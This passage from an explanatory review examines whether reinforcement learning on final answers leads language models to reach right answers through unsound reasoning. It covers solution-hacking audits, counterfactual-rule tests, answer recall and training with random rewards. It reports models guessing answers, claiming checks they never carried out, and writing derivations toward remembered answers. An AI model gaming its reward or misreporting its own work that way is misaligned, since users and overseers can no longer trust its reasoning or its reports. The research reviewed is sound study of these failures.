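|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models got 80.1% of the answers right but solved only 39.7% of the problems soundly, so half of their right answers had a flawed solution. Logical fallacies made up about 60% of the flawed solutions and guessing about 34%. The striking IMO result comes from only 13 answers. IMO problems require full proofs, and finding the answer can be much easier than proving it.

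Guo and colleagues also say in their introduction that 57.7% of the solutions sampled from OpenMathReasoning, a public training set, contain flaws. But their results table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers with *sound* reasoning. The counts agree with the table, since 30 of 52 are sound, which leaves 42% flawed.

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, found a wider gap. They tested 29 models on 200 new problems, which they commissioned from olympiad-level medallists so that the models could not have seen them. Some problems ask for the best constant in an inequality, such as the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. Others ask which relation, such as ≤ or ≥, belongs between two expressions.

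Answers to such problems are often easy to find without a proof. In the example, setting a = b = 1 shows that C can't be more than 2, and 2 is the right answer. But this one case doesn't show that the inequality holds for all other values of a and b. On the relation problems, which have six options, always choosing the most common answer would give the right answer 26% of the time.

Four language-model judges checked the steps, each for one kind of fault: generalising from a few examples, leaving logical gaps, approximating where the problem needs exact values, and miscalculating. A solution counted as correct overall only if its answer was right and all four judges passed it.

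| Model | Right answers (%) | Right and passed by all judges (%) | Share of right answers that failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5 | 6.0 | 92 |
| o4-mini | 65.0 | 15.5 | 76 |
| o1 | 62.5 | 8.0 | 87 |
| GPT-4o | 37.5 | 3.0 | 92 |
| o3 | 37.0 | 21.0 | 43 |

These results come from a setting that limited how much the reasoning models could write, and o3 reached about 31% overall when it could write more. The most common fault by far was a logical gap, which the judge found in 85% of all solutions, right or wrong. A gap can be a false step or a true step without a justification. The prompt asked for rigorous solutions, so marking gaps as faults is fair, but the rate measures incomplete proofs as well as bad methods.

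The judges also make errors. Sheng and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.93 against human labels (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of faults found). That average includes the perfect score of a fifth judge, which only compares final answers. The judge for miscalculations agreed with the humans 71% of the time. A solution fails if any one of the four judges flags it, so each judge's false alarms can increase the number of sound solutions that fail.

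The gaps were smaller in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), which contains over 5,000 model-written proofs that people checked. When a right answer counted only if the proof was also correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy, while o3 lost almost 30%.

Even on easy problems, right answers can often come with flawed reasoning if the models are weak or the standard is strict. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. It counts a right answer as flawed if its reasoning scores below 0.8 on a quality scale. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, 55% of right answers were flawed by this standard, though the rate depends heavily on the cutoff.

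### Solution hacking in eleven models

Ren and colleagues carried out the broadest audit of recent models for what they call solution hacking. To decide whether a solution is a hack, they ask whether the shortcut replaces an essential step, whether it avoids the skill being tested, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that it fits some of the conditions.

Eleven models produced 3,528 solutions to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from three contest-level sets and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very difficult questions written by experts.

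A panel of three language models, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, judged the solutions by majority vote without seeing the reference answers. To test the panel, Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions, one expert per solution. The study is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed, according to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026).

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at contest level and 37.4% on HLE. These are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, even though Ren and colleagues define a solution hack as having the right answer. They attribute the two higher rates to all eleven models, but the rates in their results table average about 29% across the eleven and 33% across the six they tested first, so the two higher rates fit the six better.

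The share of right answers that the panel flagged is closer to a false-positive rate. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview has the lowest share, at 8.2%, and GPT-4.1, an older model that serves as a weak reference, has the highest, at 44.1%. Most of the others are near 20%, including GPT-5.5 at 21.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 23.7%.

Two scoring rules affect these figures. No model judged its own solutions, so a panel member's solution counted as a hack only if both other judges agreed, while any other model's solution needed two votes out of three. This lowers the measured hack rate for panel members, including Gemini, which has the lowest rate. The grader also accepted numerical answers within 5% of the reference, such as 981 for 979, so some "right" answers may be wrong, and a rough numerical search gets more credit than it would in a real examination.

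Unflagged solutions can also be unsound. Ren and colleagues ran a separate checker on individual steps, and it found errors in 53% of the solutions that had reached the right answer and counted as clean. Solution hacking therefore excludes some false positives and includes some sound solutions.

### Are the rates lower bounds?

Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the hacks that experts had confirmed (40 of 103) and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions (32 of 190). But a judge with these error rates doesn't always undercount. If the true rate of hacking is t, the panel should flag a share of

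0.61t + 0.17(1 − t)

When half the solutions are hacks, the panel flags 39%, which is too low. When a tenth are hacks, it flags about 21%, more than double the true rate, because it mistakenly flags some of the many clean solutions. Missed hacks and mistaken flags cancel out at a true rate of about 30%, and the panel undercounts only above that. For ten of the eleven models, the reported share of hacked right answers is below 30%, so those figures would be too high if the error rates were constant.

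But the error rates can't be constant, because a judge that wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions could not have flagged only 2.2% of the easy ones. The expert sample also contained extra flagged solutions by design, which distorts both error rates.

A calculation in Ren and colleagues' appendix accounts for the sampling better. It applies the share of flagged solutions that experts confirmed, and the share of unflagged ones that they considered hacks, to the full set. For the three strongest models at the time, assessed by an earlier, single judge, this raises the estimated rate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. The error rates published for each subject give smaller increases in mathematics and chemistry, to about 33% in both.

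This is reasonable evidence that the judge undercounted hacks across all the solutions from those three models. It doesn't cover the other models or separate right answers from wrong ones, so the range of 8.2% to 44.1% may be too low or too high. The expert labels are also uncertain because only one person labelled each solution.

### When a check proves the answer

Some of the flagged solutions may be sound. One searches for six consecutive primes with a given product. By unique factorisation, no other set of primes has that product, so a match is conclusive. Ren and colleagues object that the match shows only that the candidate fits the product, but the problem requires nothing more. Searching near the sixth root of the product also makes sense, because that root must lie between the smallest and largest of the six primes.

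The same is true of their introductory example, a model that solves a quadratic equation by trying values until it finds the roots. A quadratic has at most two roots, so if the model finds two different values and verifies both, it has proved that there are no more.

In other cases, the model checked its answer incompletely. One model had to find the greatest possible length of a tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It called a formula "known", checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and then substituted 1,038. Those checks don't establish that the formula holds for 1,038 points. In a chemistry problem, a model recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it has the required 81% of metal by mass, but never calculated the figures for the rival compounds. Those figures are 87% and 77%, so calculating them would have ruled out those compounds.

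Guess-and-check is a sound method when the check rules out every other answer and the model actually carries it out. A model may not do so, however. One claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, when the number equals 23² × 1867. Rewarding a conclusive search does not reward an unsound solution, though an examiner may still want to know whether a student can derive the answer, which a search doesn't show.

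Reclassifying such cases would probably not change the overall results much, because numerical search and enumeration make up about 16% of the hacks in mathematics, while guessed formulas and guessed answers make up 69%. These shares are rough, because the judge and the experts agreed on the type of hack less than half the time.

### What happens when the prompt forbids shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also tested whether models could solve problems without the shortcuts. They gave the three panel models 336 hard problems each, with a standard prompt and with four prompts that discouraged hacking. One banned specific shortcuts, one required proof that the answer was necessary, and one explained the grading rule but allowed exhaustive search where appropriate. The strictest required the model to commit to a method in advance and label each key step as derived or guessed.

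All four let the model say that it could not solve the problem rigorously, because without that option it might hide its shortcut instead of giving up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* uses an abstention option for the same reason.

| Prompt | Right answers (%) | Solutions flagged (%) | Right and unflagged (%) | Abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5 | 22.3 | 34.7 | 0.0 |
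| Explained grading rule | 39.8 | 12.6 | 35.1 | 13.1 |
| Banned shortcuts | 38.3 | 10.5 | 34.8 | 13.2 |
| Proof of necessity | 37.6 | 9.6 | 34.1 | 16.5 |
| Method fixed in advance | 33.3 | 6.9 | 31.3 | 22.5 |

Ren and colleagues argue that the models mostly could not have derived the answers they had hacked, because forbidding the hacks turned most of those answers into abstentions rather than sound solutions. Results from the milder prompts support this well. Explaining the grading rule nearly halved the flagged share but barely changed the right, unflagged share.

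The strictest prompt did more harm, cutting accuracy by 8.2 points. About two-fifths of that loss, 3.4 points, came from right answers that the panel would have accepted. In physics, where few right answers had been hacks, nearly all of the loss came from acceptable answers.

The prompts helped on some contest problems. When models were told to prove necessity, the share of contest mathematics solutions that were right and unflagged rose from 51.9% to 56.2%, which suggests that the models had sometimes taken a shortcut when they could have derived the answer. But the prompts and the judge use the same criteria, so in all of these results a model could also have lowered its flagged share by writing solutions that look more like derivations.

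### Newer versions and newer models

Hacking mostly became rarer from one version of a model to the next. Ren and colleagues compared versions within three model families on the same 289 problems, using one outside judge for each family.

| Family | Versions, oldest to newest | Solutions flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5, 39.1, 37.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7, 14.9, 13.4 |
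| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3, 43.2, 20.4, 35.2 |

The judges differ between model families, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 is the exception to the trend, with a higher flagged share and lower accuracy than its predecessor. Better models also get stuck less often, so the flagged share may fall partly because they guess less.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of models released since August 2026. In the nearest recent work, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists re-marked benchmark results. They sorted the disputed cases into faulty questions, grading errors and wrong answers by the model, but did not assess whether the right answers had sound derivations. Ren and colleagues' own experts found that about 3% of the problems they sampled had wrong reference answers or impossible conditions.

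### Whether the reward is responsible

An audit of a finished model can't by itself show what caused the flaws in its solutions. Guo and colleagues treat the flaws they found as a sign of reward hacking, but the same flaws could come from pre-training text, worked examples in later training, or the difficulty of the problems. To show that the reward made them more common, researchers would at least need to know how common they were before the model was trained with that reward.

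None of these audits provides that comparison. Even the Qwen3-4B study, in which the researchers controlled the reward, gives no false-positive rate for the base model. If a third of the base model's right answers already had unsound solutions, answer-only training might have increased the number of right answers without changing that share.

Comparisons between models don't single out the reward as the cause either. Sheng and colleagues found that 92% of the right answers from GPT-4o, a general chat model, failed the checks on their steps, compared with 87% for o1 and 43% for o3, which are specialised reasoning models. If answer rewards were the main source of unsound solutions, one might expect the reasoning models to do worse. This is weak evidence, though, because the models' training isn't fully disclosed and they differ in many other ways.

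Ren and colleagues suggest that guessing and checking is a rational policy under RLVR, since it sometimes earns a reward and giving up never does. They present this as a conjecture, "without claiming causality", and say a controlled training experiment is the natural way to test it.

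## Do models fall back on memorised rules when a problem changes them?

Language models often apply a familiar rule even when a problem tells them to use a different one. It is much less clear that training on answers causes this.

Researchers test whether models fall back on memorised rules by giving them counterfactual problems, which state a rule contrary to the usual one so that the usual rule gives a wrong answer. For example, 2 + 3 × 4 is normally 14, because multiplication comes first. If the problem says that addition comes first, the answer is (2 + 3) × 4 = 20. A model that always applies the usual rule will do well on ordinary arithmetic but answer 14 here.

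Researchers saw this behaviour before RLVR had a name. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks under normal and altered conditions. In one altered task, the models added two-digit numbers in base 9, where 45 + 36 is 82 instead of 81. The models usually did better than chance under the altered conditions, but consistently worse than under the normal ones.

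A model could fail such a task just because it misunderstood the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added a simpler question to each task to check for this. For base 9 addition, they asked which number comes after a given one, such as 20 after 18. If a model can answer that but still adds in base 10, it has understood the instruction but failed to apply it.

### Chen and colleagues' experiment

Chen and colleagues used a counterfactual test to support their theory that answer rewards push models towards shortcuts. They took 500 problems from the MATH test set and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each one with an altered rule. After an audit, they dropped the unsolvable problems and kept 472. A response counted as right only if it followed the altered rule.

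*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, used this kind of test and includes some of the failures. In one, the model had to evaluate (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0, doing addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. Under that rule the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the denominator is −2, so the answer is 3. The model multiplied first, got −2 for the numerator, and answered 1.

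The 2026 experiment compares three small open models under outcome supervision and step supervision. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Model | Supervision | Ordinary problems (%) | Counterfactual problems (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0 | 38.1 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.9 | 58.7 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2 | 43.6 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.1 | 73.4 | 7.7 |
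| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.4 | 22.0 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.8 | 36.8 | 11.0 |

The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B score less than 2 points apart on ordinary problems but almost 30 points apart on counterfactual ones.

Chen and colleagues also find that under outcome supervision the gap is wider for the 7B model than for the 3B model. They suggest that larger models may be better at memorising shortcuts without reasoning more flexibly. But the 7B model also does better on the counterfactual problems, and its gap is wider mainly because it scores higher on the ordinary ones. Both models lose about the same share of their ordinary accuracy, 44% for the 3B and 45% for the 7B. Under process supervision, the 7B model has the smaller gap.

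The responses give more direct evidence of a habit. Models trained on outcomes often restated the new rule, such as addition now coming before multiplication, but then calculated in the usual order. The models had clearly processed the instruction in those cases, but Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

They also don't report how many wrong answers match the usual rule. For 2 + 3 × 4 with addition first, an answer of 14 suggests that the model fell back on the usual rule, while 24 suggests an arithmetic mistake. The table counts both as failures, so the gap includes ordinary mistakes on unfamiliar problems.

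In the 2025 paper, three PhD students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 93% to be unambiguous and 95% solvable. They didn't check whether Gemini's reference answers were right, so some are probably wrong. Those errors can't explain most of the gap, though, because the process-supervised 7B model matched the reference answers on 73% of the problems.

### What the probes measured

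Chen and colleagues then looked inside the models for traces of the altered rule. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from those numbers. If its predictions are accurate, the hidden state contains the fact in an easily readable form.

For this test they wrote problems in which a symbol had an unusual meaning, such as "+" for multiplication. At every layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, they trained one probe to identify the printed symbol and another to identify the operation it stood for. In the outcome-trained models, the symbol probe was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer, but the operation probe stayed close to chance throughout. In the process-trained models, the operation probe's accuracy rose in layers 16 to 24.

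They interpret this as evidence that outcome training filters the real logic out of the model's representation. The result for the printed symbol is weak evidence for this, because the symbol is part of the input and should be easy to read from the first layer of almost any language model.

The result for the operation is hard to reconcile with the main table. The outcome-trained 7B model solved 43.6% of the counterfactual problems, so it must have used many of the altered rules. It may represent them in a form that a linear probe can't read, or it may handle redefined symbols worse than other changes. The probe results also come from a single run per model and don't include the models before training. If a probe already couldn't read the operation in the original Qwen2.5-7B, outcome training didn't remove it.

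### Did outcome training create the habit?

The main table has the same gap, because Chen and colleagues don't give the untrained models' counterfactual scores. A model learns the usual order of operations in pre-training. Without the untrained models' scores, we can't tell whether outcome training strengthened that habit, left it unchanged, or weakened it by less than process training did.

The 2025 paper has baselines only for ordinary problems, so a wide gap after training doesn't rule out improvement on counterfactual ones. On MATH, answer-only training raised the 3B model from 62.2% to 64.6% and the 7B model from 68.8% to 74.0%. If the 7B model's counterfactual score had risen from 38% to 41% at the same time, the gap would have grown from 31 to 33 points even though the model had become better at following new rules.

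The comparison between outcome and process supervision holds pre-training constant, since both versions start from the same model. If the two versions differed only in the type of training, the comparison would be good evidence that the type matters. But the appendix lists only the software, and gives no training data, algorithm or reward model for either version.

Those details matter because the result could easily depend on what the process reward model had learned to approve. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a version of GRPO that normalises the process reward model's scores and sets the advantage at each point in a response to the sum of the normalised scores from that point on.

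It is also unclear why process rewards would help here. If both versions trained on ordinary problems, multiplying before adding was always the correct step, and a good step-scorer would have rewarded it. If the training included counterfactual problems, the outcome reward would also have discouraged the habit, because the usual rule gives a wrong answer. Perhaps only the process-supervised version was trained on altered rules, in which case the difference may come from the data. Or rewarding steps may teach a model to follow its own written reasoning more closely, including any rule it has just restated. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

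The outcome scores for the two Qwen models in the 2026 table seem to be based on the 2025 paper's counts of right answers, divided by a smaller number of problems. The 2025 paper gives scores of 64.2% and 36.0% for the 3B model, and 74.8% and 41.2% for the 7B model, which are 321, 180, 374 and 206 right answers out of 500. Dividing those counts by 472 gives 68.01%, 38.14%, 79.24% and 43.64%, exactly as in the 2026 table. But removing 28 problems should also have removed some right answers, particularly on the ordinary versions. Reusing the old counts would inflate the outcome scores by at most six points, which is small next to the differences between the two kinds of supervision.

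If the models are the same, they were trained using GRPO with a reward for the final answer, five responses per problem and five passes through the training data. The process-supervised versions would still be undocumented.

### Changed rules before and after training

A study that does have a baseline found that outcome rewards helped. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, so a jack, a king and two aces could make 24 as (11 + 13) × 1 × 1.

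They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. They also ran a navigation task in which the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" instead.

| Success under the changed rule (%) | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
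| Navigation (individual steps) | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |

Training on one rule with an outcome-based reward therefore improved performance under another, while training by imitation made it much worse. This is evidence that outcome rewards do not always tie a model to the rule it trained on. However, the gain in the card game was small, and the model had more help than in ordinary RLVR, since it received written feedback on failed attempts and could try again. The card values also came from the training task, so they were probably less ingrained than the order of operations.

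The model may still have been able to play the game despite its poor results after fine-tuning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) distinguishes whether a model can do a task from whether it follows the changed instruction. On the same card game and a box-pushing puzzle, fine-tuned models followed the instruction at first but soon stopped as training continued. The counterfactual MATH test combines ability and instruction-following in a single score.

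Some theory also supports the optimistic result. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that reinforcement learning generalises to any new mixture of solution methods, while fine-tuning is only guaranteed to do so for methods that the training data covered well. But a new mixture of methods is a milder change than a rule that contradicts pre-training.

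In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues report a before-and-after test that points the other way. They trained models with answer rewards on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of 80, each less similar to the training set than the last. The 7B model gained 7.25 points on the most similar group and lost 2.5 on the least similar. The 3B model gained 2.25 and lost 3.75. They describe the losses as a harmful bias, but the losses amount to about two and three answers out of 80. The benefit of narrow training clearly shrank as the problems became less similar to the training set, but there is little evidence that the training made the models worse at the least similar ones.

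### Reasoning models on altered competition problems and puzzles

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested whether models trained for long reasoning are more likely to fall back on familiar solutions. They altered 84 competition problems from AIME and MATH so that the original solution no longer applied, and wrote 80 trivial variants of classic puzzles. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and calculated the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the classic version.

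The table shows accuracy for six pairs, with the ordinary model or mode first and the reasoning one second.

| Comparison | Altered AIME problems (%) | Altered puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B | 45.8, 42.5 | 30.2, 38.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 45.6, 39.7 | 54.0, 50.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 43.4, 29.6 | 67.7, 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off and on | 42.7, 20.8 | 64.5, 38.0 |
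| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | 52.2, 46.1 | 65.9, 65.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 50.7, 46.7 | 73.3, 52.8 |

Reasoning usually lowered accuracy, sometimes by a lot. But the largest drops came from switching on the thinking mode within a single model, such as Qwen3, so they show an effect of long reasoning rather than of a training reward. The two pairs of separate models differed much less, and QwQ-32B did better than its counterpart on the puzzles. All these models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

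Limiting Qwen3-32B's reasoning to 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered it on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%. The model seems to need long reasoning to solve the hard problems, but that reasoning also seems to lead it back to the familiar solution. By contrast, OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 26.5% to 38.5% on the altered MATH problems when it reasoned for longer.

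Jang and colleagues also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family of models trained from Qwen2.5 with a simple right-or-wrong reward, so these results are the most relevant to the question about outcome rewards. On the altered AIME problems, the 7B version scored lower than Qwen2.5-7B (43.0% against 51.5%), while the 32B version scored higher than Qwen2.5-32B (48.9% against 45.8%). The margins of error overlap in both comparisons. The baselines were also the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, which may not be the exact models that the training started from.

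They prefer a different measure that counts only responses whose early reasoning takes the altered condition into account. Both versions score lower than Qwen2.5 on this measure, with 47.5% against 63.0% at 7B and 53.3% against 59.1% at 32B. This fits the idea that a model can understand a condition and later abandon it. But a language model judged which responses to include, and the included responses differ from model to model.

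Rewarding reasoning steps did not reliably prevent the problem in this test. Eurus-PRIME, a 7B model whose training included a process reward, scored 40.4% on the altered AIME problems, below both Qwen2.5-7B and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Jang and colleagues say they haven't identified which part of reinforcement learning causes the rigidity.

Some of their reference answers are also wrong, including those for two of the six competition problems printed as samples. One problem asks for all real x where (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, and its reference answers are 3 and −1. But x = −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3. The other assigns the numbers 1 to 9 to the letters a to i, using each once, with a to f consecutive in some order, and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The reference answer is 1/36, but (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4)/(7 × 8 × 9) is 1/84, which is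 smaller. A model that solves either problem correctly gets no credit, so errors like these could make models that reason better look more stubborn.

### Small changes that require a new method

For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve PhD students took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and wrote two altered versions of each. The simple version changes some details but can still be solved in the same way. The hard version looks almost the same as the original problem, but the original method no longer works. A second annotator checked every answer.

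In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. This is true of 20 of the 720 possible ordered choices, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the hard version to the original problem and answered 1/12.

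| Model | Original (%) | Simple change (%) | Hard change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

All 18 models in the study did worse on the hard versions. Those versions were designed to require more advanced methods, so even a model that didn't fall back on memorised rules would probably lose some accuracy. The two reasoning models in the table lost about a sixth of their original accuracy, while the other two lost about two-fifths. That doesn't suggest that training for reasoning makes models more rigid, although the reasoning models were also more capable to begin with.

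To estimate how much of the drop came from memorisation, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions to hard versions of problems the model had solved in an easier version. They attributed about 40% of the errors by o1-mini and 25% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to memorisation. With so few cases, the true share for o1-mini could easily be 20% or 60%. Memorisation accounted for a larger share of the stronger models' errors because weaker models made more basic mistakes in calculation and algebra.

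Some incorrect solutions assumed that a condition from the original problem still held, and others applied the original method without checking whether it was suitable. In a few cases, the model gave the result required in the original problem, even though that problem was not in the prompt.

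## Do models recall answers instead of deriving them?

A language model may have seen well-known mathematics problems and their answers during pre-training. It could then recall an answer and write a derivation that leads to it, and an outcome-only reward would give this full credit. There is good evidence that one widely used family of models has memorised public test problems. It is much less certain how many of its right answers depend on that memory.

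### Asking for the answer without any working

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* tests directly for recall. The researchers told their answer-trained model to give its final answer without any working. They used beam search, a method of finding a model's most likely outputs, to list 64 candidate answers to each problem, then checked whether the right answer was among them.

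It was there for 33% to 73% of the samples, depending on the problem set. The figure was 83% for solutions with a miracle step, where the right result appears without any valid derivation, and 63% for the other kinds of false positive. The researchers suspect that in the miracle cases the model remembered the answer, failed to find a derivation that led to it, and wrote it down anyway.

As they acknowledge, this is only a correlation. An answer can also appear among the model's 64 candidates because it is easy to guess. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 50, the model could list every possibility without remembering anything. An answer like that is also easy to jump to when a derivation is going badly. Guessable answers could therefore cause both the miracle steps and the high score on the probe. So could problems short enough for the model to solve without writing out any steps.

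The annotators also found only 21 miracle steps, so a gap of 20 percentage points is about four cases. The researchers ran the probe only after the model's answer-only training, so the results can't show whether that training made recall more common.

### Training with random rewards

Training a model with a reward that contains no information is another way to find out what it already knows. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that Alibaba specialised for mathematics. They used GRPO and varied only the rule for awarding a 1 or a 0. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems from MATH.

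| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that had won the majority vote | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The exact odds had little effect on the final gain. Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points whether the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, though at different speeds. With a 0% chance, nothing changed, because every advantage was zero.

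Some of the other rewards are easier to explain. Shao, Li and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them still reinforced mostly correct reasoning. To match any answer, the model also had to state its own in a form the program could read.

These gains mostly didn't carry over to other model families. Meta's Llama models often stayed the same or got worse under the random and incorrect rewards. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models improved substantially only with true rewards.

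The gains also shrank on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true rewards. On the 2025 competition, whose problems are newer than the training data of any model in the study, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### How clipping can amplify a habit

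When rewards are assigned by coin toss, GRPO gives a good response a negative advantage as often as a positive one, so its expected advantage is zero. The random-reward result therefore can't be explained by saying that most of the model's responses were good and so received most of the rewards.

Shao, Li and colleagues instead point to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much an update can gain from changing a probability. The algorithm often makes several updates from one batch of responses. For each token in a response, it tracks the ratio

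r = (token's probability now) / (token's probability when the policy wrote the response)

If the response has advantage A, the algorithm tries to increase the smaller of rA and clip(r)A, where clip(r) limits the ratio r to between 0.8 and 1.2 (developers can choose other limits). Once a token with a positive advantage has a ratio above 1.2, raising its probability further doesn't increase that quantity, so the algorithm stops pushing the probability up. It likewise stops pushing down the probability of a token with a negative advantage once the ratio falls below 0.8.

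With a coin-toss reward, a token is equally likely to have a positive or a negative advantage.

| Current ratio | Push if the advantage is positive | Push if the advantage is negative | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

On average, clipping therefore pulls a token's probability back towards its earlier value when it moves too far in either direction. But a probability can't be more than 1, so the pull is lopsided for tokens that already have a high probability.

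A token that starts with a probability of 0.85, an example also used in the slides for *Spurious Rewards*, has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. Its probability can never reach that limit, so the average push on it is never downward. If random updates take its probability below the lower limit of 0.68, the average push is upward. Over many updates, the net effect is to raise the token's probability. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either one. With these settings, the upper limit is out of reach for any token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

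Each new batch of responses comes from the updated policy, so small increases can add up. Training could thus strengthen the model's existing habits without any information about which ones are good.

To test the idea, Shao, Li and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. One was to switch it off, and the other two were to change the batch sizes so that the algorithm made only one update per batch, which keeps the ratio at 1. None of these runs reproduced the gain within 650 steps. However, repeated runs without clipping varied a lot, and some improved by chance. Shao and colleagues originally left the exact mechanism for future work, but in their February 2026 revision they attribute the gain to clipping bias.

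### The habit of reasoning in code

Amplifying a habit raises the score only if the habit helps. Shao, Li and colleagues identified a helpful one in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they call code reasoning. The model can't run code, but it often writes a Python program as part of its solution and then predicts what the program would print. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, gave the output as 10.816653826391969, and correctly answered 3√13.

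Before training, 65% of the model's responses to MATH-500 contained code. Of those responses, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) During training with random rewards, the share containing code rose as high as 95.6%.

The difference in accuracy could mean only that the model uses code on easier problems. Shao, Li and colleagues therefore made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use code more often, without any training, by forcing every response to begin "Let's solve this using Python." Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%. This is good evidence that using code helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B in particular.

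More frequent use of code probably doesn't account for the whole gain. If every response used code and was right 60.9% of the time, accuracy would rise by 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues also tried rewarding responses only if they contained no Python. The format reward then stopped helping, as they had predicted, but the incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. They suggest that training also encourages other useful habits, such as not repeating text.

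### What a random reward can show

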